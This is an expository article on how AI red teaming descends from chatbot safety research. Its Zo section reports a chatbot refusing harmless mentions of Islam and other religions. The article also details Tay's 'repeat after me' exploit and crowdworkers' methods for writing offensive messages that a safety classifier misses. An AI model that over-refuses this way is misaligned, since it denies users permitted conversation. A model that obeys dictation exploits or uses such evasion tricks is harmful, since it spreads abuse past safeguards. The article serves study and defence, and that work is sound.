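# From chatbot toxicity research to frontier model red teaming: how the methods were passed on

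## Red teaming, chatbot safety and how a line of descent can be shown

Red teaming, in artificial intelligence, is the practice of trying to make an AI system behave badly in order to find and fix its faults. Developers red team their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before release, and often afterwards too. A tester might insult the model, invent a role for it to play, or ask it directly for something dangerous. Much of this work is now automated. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, and 190 of them were automated.

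Between 2016 and 2021, a much smaller group of researchers was trying to stop chatbots from saying offensive things, a problem that Microsoft's Tay had made notorious in 2016. They paid people to provoke the bots, trained classifiers on the resulting conversations and retrained the bots. Modern red-teaming exercises look similar, but establishing whether they descend from this older work requires documentary evidence.

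The term "red teaming" is loose. A common starting point is *What is red teaming?*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. It defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. It adds that testers often look for flaws in data, infrastructure and applications as well as in what the model writes. Its four case studies are narrower. In each, people or other models mostly prompted a model or a product that runs on one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, used the term eight times, but Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) complained in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that it left open which harms testers should look for, who should do the testing and what should happen to the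 results.

A red-teaming exercise can prove that a fault exists but not that there are no others. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore advises treating a result as a snapshot under particular conditions and never as an assurance of safety.

### Chatbots then and assistants now

An open-domain chatbot is designed to converse on any subject, while a closed-domain chatbot completes one kind of task, such as booking a table.

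Google's Meena is a good example of an open-domain chatbot. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained it on 40 billion words filtered from public social media conversations. Its only training objective was to predict, one word fragment at a time, the reply a person had written, given up to seven turns of the conversation. This objective did not favor kind replies over cruel ones, so the model could reproduce whatever the filter missed.

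Roller, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook (2020) also trained a chatbot on Reddit in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, using 1.5 billion examples, each a comment and the thread above it. They then trained the model further on a smaller set of dialogues meant to teach personality, knowledge and empathy. They reported that this step could also reduce the toxicity (rude, hateful or otherwise offensive language) that a model picks up from a large corpus.

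Both teams judged their bots mainly by how human or how engaging the conversation was. Google's crowdworkers, who were paid to do small online tasks, chatted about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns and marked whether each reply made sense and was specific. Adiwardana and colleagues note that they gave no one an incentive to chat adversarially. People found Facebook's best model more engaging than Meena by 75% to 25%. A bot could do well on either measure and still say vile things to the rare user who provoked it, so safety needed a different kind of test.

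Today's assistants are first trained on the same prediction task, then go through further stages described in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024). Developers fine-tune the model on examples of particular tasks to make its responses to requests relevant, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the assistant towards replies that the second model scores highly. The finished assistant may work inside an email program or a code review system and may call other software. A chatbot of 2020 could do harm only by what it said, whereas an assistant can also give a criminal working technical help or take a damaging action in another program.

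### How researchers count failures

A safety classifier is a separate model that labels a message as safe or unsafe. Suppose that 10 out of 100 messages are unsafe, and that the classifier labels 12 messages as unsafe and is right about 8 of them.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| No alarm | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier catches: 8 of 10, or 80%. F1 combines the two:

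$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

Researchers usually write this F1 score as 73, on a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracy would be a poor substitute. This classifier labels 94 messages correctly, but a useless one that never flagged a message would still label 90 correctly, and its F1 would be 0.

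F1 also depends on how common unsafe messages are in the test. If the same classifier is given 1,000 messages, still with 10 unsafe ones, and its rate of false alarms stays the same, it will raise 44 wrong alarms alongside its 8 right ones, and F1 will drop to 26. Scores from a test set full of deliberate provocations are therefore a poor guide to how often the alarms would be right in ordinary chat.

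Attack success rate is the share of attempts that an evaluator judges to have produced a harmful output. The evaluator may be a person, another language model or a crude keyword search. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers compare these rates far too freely. They consider two rates comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate and each rate validly measures its own quantity. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A similar problem arises when one team counts single attempts and another lets the attacker retry. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts will produce at least one success 65% of the time.

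Attack success rates vary even with the wording of the testers' instructions. Feffer and colleagues turned five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and had one attacking model use them in 22,500 attacks on five target models. Success rates were higher with instructions that included examples of harm and lower with instructions that explicitly defined the harm.

In multi-turn testing, the evaluator looks at several exchanges and judges each message in light of what came before it. For example, "Yes, every one of them" is harmless as a reply to a question about vaccinating puppies, but hateful as a reply to a question about whether members of an ethnic group deserve to die.

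All these measures depend on people's labels, and people disagree about what is offensive. Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which independent raters give the same label, corrected for chance. The correction is needed because two raters who each mark 90% of messages as safe, at random, will agree on 82% of them. Kappa, the usual statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Meena's raters agreed 76% of the time on whether a reply made sense, but this gave only 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic.

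### Two claimed ancestries

One account of AI red teaming starts with Cold War military exercises and continues through computer security, while another starts with content moderation and dialogue research, the field that built chatbots.

The term "red team" supports the security account. In US war games of the 1960s, a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours back to Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century Prussian army tabletop game in which the red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency took up red teams in the 1980s to probe classified computer systems, and "tiger teams" did similar work for other organisations in the 1990s.

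The line of descent runs through people and institutions as well as the term "red teaming". *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes how companies that had once threatened hackers later hired them as professional security testers. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and widened its scope from security holes to failures such as offensive or false content. In 2020 a group led by OpenAI published a report that presented red teaming as a way for institutions to scrutinise AI systems. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, by Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), also traces the practice to military and security work. Its view carries some weight because its co-authors include the founder of Microsoft's AI red team and the head of red teaming at OpenAI.

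The link between AI and cyber red teaming is weakest in method. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) propose that both professions treat AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, because attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whether it is a model or ordinary software. But the proposal concerns future practice, and the review they draw on found that the two communities operate mostly independently. The review's papers on AI red teams reported no scanning or vulnerability analysis, both standard stages of a cyber engagement, and none of its papers on cyber red teams described an attack on an AI component. Some security professionals would reject the connection altogether. One told Singh and colleagues that peers look at tests for fairness or ethics and say "that's not really red-teaming".

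The argument that red teaming descends from content moderation starts with the similarity of the work. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note that red teams look for nearly the same things that social media moderators remove: hate speech, harassment, graphic violence, self-harm, child abuse and misinformation. Social media companies discovered the problem through user complaints and bad press, gave it first to their own engineers and later relied on contingent labour. In their account, AI companies are following the same course. The argument is persuasive about working conditions, which are its main concern. As history, it relies on parallels, and Gillespie and colleagues say it is not based on any particular empirical study. Singh and colleagues give more of a narrative, in which the major developers in 2022 were hiring hackers and experts,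 passing moderation to crowdworkers and automating content filters, so that methods from both security testing and content moderation were in use in the same year.

The link between dialogue research and red teaming is documented. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues observed that when developers use language models as red teamers, they train the offensiveness classifiers on existing collections such as Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a set of conversations in which crowdworkers provoked Facebook's chatbots. Those classifiers cover only the kinds of offence that the collection contains, so gaps in the older work carry over into the newer work.

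Frontier model red teaming could descend from both computer security and chatbot safety research. In 2019, Facebook's dialogue researchers took an idea from a secure-programming contest, so some security thinking had reached chatbot research before anyone red teamed a frontier model.

How much AI red teaming seems to have narrowed depends on which earlier practice it is traced to. Majumdar and colleagues describe red teaming as originally an exercise in critical thinking, in which a team questioned the assumptions behind a plan, ideally before anyone had carried it out. They argue that AI companies have narrowed this to a search for flaws in a finished model. They want red teams to work through seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement, and to ask at the outset whether the problem needs AI at all. AI red teaming is narrower than military practice. But if its working method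 came from dialogue research, it has narrowed less, because dialogue researchers worked on finished bots from the start, provoking them and recording what they said.

Red teaming's origins in security may also have narrowed the field. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use red-teaming datasets. They argue that the adversarial tradition leads people to picture a threat as a malicious actor or an unexpected query, and to overlook harms that need no attacker, such as a model treating speakers of some dialects worse than others. A practitioner quoted by Singh and colleagues said, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

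### What counts as descent

Similar methods do not prove that one team learned from another. Anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot will say vile things is likely to end up asking people to provoke it, so two teams can adopt this method independently. Four other kinds of evidence are better for showing that a method was passed on.

Reused data is the strongest evidence that one line of research descends from another, since two groups would not produce the same dataset independently. The next strongest is a statement by researchers that they took a method from an earlier paper or measured their results against it. A bare citation in a list of related work shows only that they knew the earlier paper existed. Shared authors show that know-how could have passed between projects. For example, Emily Dinan, Jing Xu and Jason Weston helped to build the chatbot that Roller and colleagues described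 and also wrote papers on making such chatbots safe.

Shared task design is the hardest evidence to judge because it is difficult to distinguish from mere resemblance. The five templates that Feffer and colleagues rewrote in 2026 included Facebook's instructions for provoking chatbots, Anthropic's instructions and those of the UK's AI Security Institute. All five could be used in the same experiment, so the tasks are closely similar in form. That does not show that anyone copied Facebook, and the texts differ in substance. Facebook's defined categories of harm, while Anthropic's gave no examples and relied on the worker's judgement. A shared design is good evidence of descent when the details match and there is proof that the later team knew the earlier work.

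Once descent is established, a feature of the chatbot work counts as *kept* if later teams still use it in recognisable form, even under another name. It counts as *lost* if later teams knew of it but don't use it in their published work. Companies disclose only part of their testing, so they may still do privately what they no longer describe. A finding or belief counts as *overturned* only if later evidence contradicted it. A method that merely fell out of use counts as lost, and may still have been right.

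## Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and what its makers concluded

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages on Twitter. Chatbot safety researchers cited it for years as the failure they wanted to prevent. Some of the lessons they drew depended on how the failure happened, which Microsoft never fully explained.

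Microsoft had reason to expect a calmer launch. In 2014 it had released Xiaoice, a chatbot for casual conversation, in China. On the day Tay appeared, Fortune (2016) reported that Xiaoice was talking to 15 million people on the social network Weibo. Two days later, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that Xiaoice had about 40 million users, and that its success had made the company wonder whether a similar bot would appeal to people in a very different culture.

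### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft designed Tay to talk like a 19-year-old American girl and aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. According to Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016), the company apparently trained the bot on a lot of online text, then added fixed lines written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft promised on its website that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

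Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) from tweets and the archives of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. The board's first thread about Tay opened at 11:00. For almost six hours its users provoked the bot more or less at random, which amused them but achieved little else. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by chance that the command "repeat after me" made Tay copy whatever came next. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions and a demonstration on 4chan.

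Matt Scherer, writing for the Future of Life Institute (2016), recounted that Tay was soon tweeting that the Holocaust was "made up", supporting a genocide of Mexicans and sexually insulting the game developer Zoe Quinn. The tweets had no consistent outlook. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) noted that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also said it loved feminism. By then it had sent more than 96,000 tweets. Tay signed off just after midnight, and Microsoft deleted many of the worst messages, which some users protested under the hashtag #JusticeForTay.

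### How Tay came to post what it did

The best-documented cause of Tay's offensive tweets is dictation. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes on computer security, argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that users had taught Tay nothing. By his account, they typed "repeat after me" and then something vile, Tay repeated it, and they circulated a screenshot of that last line as if it were Tay's own. Ottenheimer had looked through tens of thousands of tweets and found that almost all the objectionable ones were dictated. The Verge was more cautious, attributing "many" of the nastiest tweets to copying.

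A report in Fortune (2016) pointed out that earlier chatbots such as SmarterChild had also repeated users' statements to keep the conversation going. Thomas found a "repeat after me" rule in the files of ALICE, an open-source chatbot, and concluded that Microsoft had used ALICE's rules or something similar and forgotten to remove this one. That is a plausible guess, but Thomas had no access to Tay's code.

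Tay also made offensive remarks that nobody had asked it to repeat. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A reporter for MIT Technology Review teased the bot about pop singers, and it replied with a remark about rape. An IEEE Spectrum article copied in the AI Incident Database presented the Gervais reply as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language and was using it unprompted.

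A chatbot's offensive replies can also come from its original training data. In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity showed that one of Tay's wittier answers duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and he suspected that many of the replies that attracted attention were near-copies of old tweets. He thought it entirely possible that Tay learned nothing after its launch. Thomas first wrote that phrases users dictated to Tay entered its language system and resurfaced in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding none.

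Microsoft meant Tay to adapt in some way. It told the public that the bot would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people, and Walker (2016) quoted one of its developers making a similar claim on launch day. But trolls could corrupt Tay for other users only if their conversations changed what the bot said to everybody, and whether that happened remains unknown. The answer matters because each explanation calls for a different repair: deleting a command, cleaning the training data, or no longer learning from the public.

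### Microsoft's explanation and the case against it

Lee apologised on 25 March. He wrote that Microsoft had filtered Tay, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested it under various conditions, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he wrote, but had made a "critical oversight" about this one. DeepMind researchers quoted his sentence about the oversight in 2022, when they used one language model to attack another. Lee took full responsibility for failing to foresee the attack. He did not say what the vulnerability was, although the "repeat after me" command fits the description best.

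Some evidence supports Lee's claim of preparation. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reported that Tay had prepared responses on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner in a police chokehold in 2014. Tay also gave almost identical replies condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, which suggests a rule for that topic. The rule may not have been there at launch, since a Washington Post journalist suspected that staff had stepped in during the day. It covered only the campaign's name, so it did not prevent Tay's insult to Zoe Quinn, Gamergate's best-known target.

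The phrase "coordinated attack" accurately describes the evening but not the whole day. According to Thomas's timeline, there was little coordination until the instructions appeared at 16:55. A single overlooked attack also can't explain the Gervais reply or the remark to the MIT Technology Review reporter. Tay said these things to people who were barely trying to provoke it, so its fault was more general.

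Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, rejected the idea that Microsoft had merely overlooked something. All three work on computer ethics, and in 2008 they had argued that designers and deployers of artificial agents share responsibility for the harm those agents do, even if they had no idea how the agents would behave. They applied this argument to learning software, which they define as any software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. In their view, such software is always open to the kind of manipulation used on Tay. They argued that developers may not be able to predict a particular failure but can expect unforeseen ones, and must take steps before release to limit the damage.

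They asked four things of developers and lawmakers:

- a controlled environment for the software's early learning, with volunteers instead of the general public;
- better law, and something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people;
- openness about what the developers do not know;
- more testing, more filtering and longer delays before the public meets the software.

They also wanted people to monitor Tay's output closely, especially on the first day, and claimed that the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets. Such monitoring seems feasible, even though Tay sent 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, an average of 100 a minute. If a reviewer needed five seconds per tweet, nine reviewers working at once could have kept up with the average, with a few more for busy periods. Microsoft could have afforded that, and Facebook was already using people to make the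 final decision on what its assistant M said.

Miller and colleagues assumed that Tay learned live, which weakens their case. If users dictated the worst tweets, the fault lay in a fixed rule in ordinary software and had little to do with the special dangers of learning software. This hardly excuses Microsoft. Thomas blamed poor quality control, since a tester who knew older chatbots could have found the command in minutes. One reader of Thomas's blog recalled being banned from chatrooms in the late 1990s for making bots flood them with text. The outcome was therefore foreseeable, but for a simpler reason than the one Miller and colleagues gave.

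The alternative they praised, Candid, was also less of a substitute for Tay than they thought. It was a social media platform whose software scored users' posts as positive or negative and held back the worst. Because Candid generated no speech, it could not embarrass its makers as Tay had. Anyone who wanted a bot that talked still had Microsoft's problem, although scoring messages would turn out to be a useful part of the solution.

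### Zo and the price of avoidance

Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March while testing it. The bot got stuck in a loop, sending "You are too fast, please take a rest" to itself and several other accounts several times a second. Fortune (2016) reported that the messages filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft took Tay offline again.

Microsoft released a successor, Zo, on Kik in December 2016 and made it avoid contentious subjects. In July 2018 Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin complained in Quartz that Zo would not engage with even innocent mentions of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, but would discuss Christianity. Zo was sympathetic when Stuart-Ulin told it about being bullied, but declined to talk about religion when the message said the bullying was for being Muslim. Researchers now call declining or deflecting a harmless request over-refusal. Zo's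 over-refusal most affected people from the groups that the rule was presumably meant to protect.

The avoidance was also unreliable. In 2017, during a chat about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Qur'an was "very violent". A rule that checks the user's message for sensitive words cannot stop the bot from raising a sensitive subject itself. Microsoft retired Zo in stages during 2019.

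Xiaoice, the example of a well-behaved chatbot, also ran into trouble. In 2017 it disappeared for a time from a Chinese messaging service after a political faux pas, and later versions avoided politically sensitive questions. Its years without a major scandal had been a poor guide to what would happen with Tay on Twitter, where the users were different and so were the standards for an unacceptable answer.

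### From an embarrassment to a research agenda

Academic work on the problem was scarce at first. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) observed that people who built dialogue systems rarely discussed safety and ethics, and set out six research areas: bias, adversarial examples, privacy, safety, reinforcement learning and reproducibility. They defined safe behaviour as having no offensive or harmful effects on the people in the conversation. They attributed Tay's behaviour to slurs and racial biases in its training content.

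Their experiment makes this explanation more credible. They used automatic detectors to look for hate speech and offensive language in four popular dialogue datasets, then trained two standard chatbot models, HRED and VHRED, on the Twitter dataset and checked the models' replies with the same detectors.

| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter conversations | 0.63% | 3.63% |
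| Reddit politics | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Film dialogue | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Ubuntu technical support | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| HRED, most probable replies | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| HRED, random sampling | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| VHRED, most probable replies | 0.06% | 0.48% |
| VHRED, random sampling | 0.47% | 3.60% |

With random sampling, where the model picks each word at random, weighted by its probability, both models were about as offensive as the tweets they had learned from. When Henderson and colleagues had the models search for the most probable reply, offensive language fell by a factor of 19 for HRED and 7.5 for VHRED, probably because the most probable reply tends to be bland. No one had provoked either model, and neither was learning from users. At VHRED's rate under random sampling, 96,000 tweets would include roughly 3,500 offensive ones. This is only an illustration, since nobody outside Microsoft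 knows how Tay chose its words or how well the company had filtered its data. The detectors also made mistakes, classing "killing a process", a common computing phrase, as discriminatory until the researchers corrected the error.

The group's adversarial examples were much milder than the posts on 4chan. For each of 20 sentences, the researchers made 1,000 small spelling changes and six paraphrases, then measured how much the replies changed. When told that the film *Inside Out* was really funny, the bot agreed. When one letter was missing from the title, it said that it hadn't found the film funny. The researchers suggested adding such examples to the training data to make the models more robust. They also suggested training a safety classifier so that developers could put an upper bound on the chance of an unsafe reply, as judged by that classifier. Both ideas resemble what chatbot researchers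 did over the next few years.

The privacy experiment was the most prescient. Henderson and colleagues hid 10 pairs of secret phrases among 10,000 ordinary exchanges and trained a simple chatbot on all of them. When they typed the first half of an unusual pair, the bot produced the second half with almost 100% accuracy. Pairs made from words in the ordinary exchanges were harder to extract.

Three years later a South Korean chatbot failed in both ways. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, launched Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted about 750,000 users in about three weeks. Users traded tips for drawing it into sexual conversation, and it made hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021. Lee Luda chose its replies from a database of about 100 million messages that women in their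 twenties had written on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Scatter Lab had obtained the messages through another of its apps, which analysed couples' chats, and some of Lee Luda's replies appeared to contain real people's names and addresses. Removing the offensive messages would not have protected the people whose private conversations it used. In April 2021 the national privacy regulator fined the company about 103 million won.

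### What the field assumed afterwards

Chatbot researchers took four working assumptions from Tay, some better supported than others. The best supported is that a public chatbot will meet hostile users. Tay and Lee Luda are clearer evidence for this than a study that predates Tay. *Real conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hill, Ford and Farreras, 2015) compared 100 instant-messaging conversations between people with 100 conversations people had with the chatbot Cleverbot. People sent Cleverbot more messages, but shorter ones, and used more profanity. Profanity isn't always abuse, and the researchers did not assign people at random to a person or a bot, so part of the difference may reflect who chooses to talk to Cleverbot.

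Researchers also concluded that a bot should not learn live from the public. Tay is weak evidence for this, because it is doubtful that Tay learned this way, but the advice is sound. Thomas quoted a developer whose own bot turned "casually racist" a day or two after activation. The developer checked the logs and traced the change to one vitriolic user. Henderson and colleagues added a more general reason, that developers cannot fully check a system before release if it goes on learning afterwards. The chatbot projects of the following years collected conversations first and retrained their models later.

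Microsoft had tested Tay before release, which complicates the third assumption, that developers should do so. But it apparently hadn't tested Tay with people trying as hard as 4chan would to make it misbehave. Lee thought that developers had to improve such systems with many people and "often in public forums", while Miller and colleagues wanted volunteers in a controlled setting. Paying people to attack a bot before its release partly satisfies both. A ZDNet article summarised in SoS-VO's *The Lesson of Microsoft's Tay* similarly advised anyone running such an experiment to imagine the worst that could happen, then "Red team it to find something worse". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Tay had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI, though this does not show that Tay led to its AI red team of 2018. Lee's post gave no details of the stress tests, so although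 other developers could learn from Microsoft's failure, they could not copy or improve on its method.

The field came to treat offensive speech as the main harm. Facebook's researchers named the problem the "Tay effect" in 2021, and posts by xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025 showed that it persisted. Yet Henderson and colleagues had worried just as much about bad medical advice, depressed users and in-car assistants that distract drivers. Offensive language was probably easier to study. A researcher can show a message to a few people and ask whether it offends them, but finding out whether a chatbot has made a depressed person worse takes a much longer and more delicate experiment.

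## Build it, break it, fix it: training a classifier on its own defeats, 2019

Microsoft kept the details of Tay's stress tests to itself, but Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) published a full method for testing a system against people determined to defeat it, in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. The researchers, most of them at Facebook, asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a safety classifier would label safe. They then retrained the classifier on those messages and had the workers try again.

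The workers attacked a classifier, with no chatbot involved. But developers can use such a classifier to check both users' messages to a chatbot and its replies, so anything the classifier misses can reach the chatbot or the user.

### From a programming contest to a classifier

The build-break-fix loop began as a contest in secure programming. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) described three contests they ran in 2015 with 116 teams. Builders had about two weeks to write a program to a specification, such as the software for a cash machine and its bank. Breakers then searched the programs for defects and submitted a test case for each one. A test case counted only if a reference program passed it and the builders' program failed it. In the last phase, builders repaired their programs, mainly to show that several reports concerned the same defect, so that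 they would lose points for it only once. Breakers who had found the same defect split the points for it, which gave them a reason to look for defects others would miss.

Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, adapted the contest to language software, reasoning that users would probably try to break any released system for fun. The programs' main task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Breakers altered real sentences slightly and succeeded when a program classified one version correctly and the other wrongly. For example, a crude program might classify "I love this movie!" correctly but classify "I'm mad for this movie!" as negative. A scoring phase replaced the fixing phase, so nobody repaired the programs. Ettinger and colleagues found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended an outside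 check.

Dinan and colleagues name both contests as their inspiration. They brought back the fixing phase as retraining, repeated the whole sequence several times and used crowdworkers instead of specialist teams. But their version lacked two earlier safeguards. No reference program can determine whether a sentence is offensive, so the worker who wrote a message also judged it. The researchers suggested a topic, such as Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger, half of the time to vary the attacks, but workers lost no points for repeating a trick that worked.

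### How the loop worked

**Build.** Dinan and colleagues trained their first classifier on Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a collection of remarks from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The data came from a project of the Wikimedia Foundation and Google's Jigsaw unit, for which Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon had crowdworkers label more than 100,000 comments (*Ex Machina*, 2016). Dinan's team used a later version and merged its six kinds of toxicity into a single offensive class, which contained about a tenth of the comments. They then trained BERT, a general-purpose language model from Google, to recognise that class.

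In the "break it" stage, workers had to write messages that the classifier marked as safe but that they considered offensive. The researchers counted a message as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". This definition left the details to the workers, but it is mainly about politeness, so dangerous advice in polite language might well count as inoffensive. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries per point, and saw the classifier's label after every try. The points were not worth money, though workers could receive bonuses for good effort.

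**Fix.** After collecting 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers retrained the classifier on them together with the Wikipedia comments.

The researchers ran three rounds of attack and retraining. In the second and third, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one, and each retraining used the attacks from all rounds so far.

The researchers took the classifier's safe examples from ConvAI2, a set of conversations in which pairs of people get to know each other by discussing their interests. Two other workers checked each message. The researchers used nine safe messages for every offensive one, roughly the proportion in the Wikipedia data, which gave 27,000 safe messages and 3,000 offensive ones.

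This mix made safe messages easy to classify. Nobody tried to write a harmless message that looked offensive, so the classifier could succeed partly by learning to tell small talk from attacks. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) used a more demanding mix in four similar rounds on hate speech with trained annotators. Only 54% of its roughly 40,000 entries were hateful, and about 15,000 were deliberately challenging variations.

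### What three rounds achieved

The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The share of their messages that succeeded fell from 74% to 31% and then to 18%. The original classifier still missed 83% of the messages that workers tried in the third round, while the classifier that had been retrained twice missed 19%.

Extra training data of any kind might have improved the classifier, so Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not asked to beat a classifier. The table shows F1 scores for the original classifier and for the final versions trained on each kind of message.

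| Test | Original | Ordinary messages | Adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Attacks, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Attacks, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| Attacks, all rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scores zero because a message entered the collection only if that classifier had missed it. The useful comparison is between 41.8 and 67.6. Training on ordinary messages helped a good deal against the first round of attacks but very little against the third, and the last 1,000 of them raised the overall score by only 0.1. Adversarial messages worked better in every round, but the final classifier still caught only half of the third-round attacks in the test, despite having trained on others from that round.

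Adversarial training also led to more false alarms. On the Wikipedia test, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 100 offensive comments, the final classifier caught about five more than the original and raised about 20 more false alarms. Some of these may have been reasonable, because the workers' standard of offensiveness differed from the one used for the Wikipedia labels. That explanation is less convincing for the friendly small talk. The reported precision and recall imply that the final classifier flagged about 3% of it, compared with 1.4% for the original and 1% for the version trained on ordinary messages. In a chatbot, each of those false alarms could interrupt a harmless conversation.

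### How the attacks changed

Raters who did not know which group a message came from examined 100 ordinary messages and 100 attacks from the first round.

| Feature | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs world knowledge | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

One attack used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word. Another was recognisable as an insult only to readers who knew that many cultures find eating cats offensive. The samples were small, so the narrower gaps could be due to chance. The lack of profanity was also partly due to the method, because the classifier already recognised swear words and let only cleaner messages through.

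By automatic count, profanity appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary messages but in only 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of the attacks in the first, second and third rounds. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the ordinary messages and 9.8% of the third-round attacks.

The attacks were subtler but not necessarily milder. Bullying fell from 60% of the ordinary sample to 28% of the adversarial one, while the share aimed at a protected class rose from 16% to 25%.

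### Replies that are offensive only in context

In a further round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a ConvAI2 conversation and asked them to continue it with an offensive reply that the classifiers would mark as safe. Their example of how context matters is "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is harmless by itself but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" The workers' own replies could be subtler. When one speaker mentioned a job at a gas station, the reply was about following a dream of not working at one.

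The workers' average score rose to 2.89, even though they now faced the classifier from the end of the third round. That classifier had been trained on isolated messages, so workers could get past it by hinting at insults whose meaning depended on the conversation. Their messages averaged 37 characters, down from 46 in the third round.

The researchers collected 3,000 of these replies, mixed them with safe ones at the same ratio and trained new classifiers, some of which could see the earlier conversation. Each figure is the average F1 score over five training runs.

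| Classifier | Without conversation | With conversation |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| BERT | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| BERT, with conversation and reply marked as separate | 59.0 | 66.4 |

The best classifier gained 7.4 points from the conversation, well beyond the variation of about two points between runs. fastText, which averages the meanings of the words, did worse with the conversation, probably because the extra text outweighed the reply. The score of 59.0 without the conversation shows that many replies were recognisable on their own.

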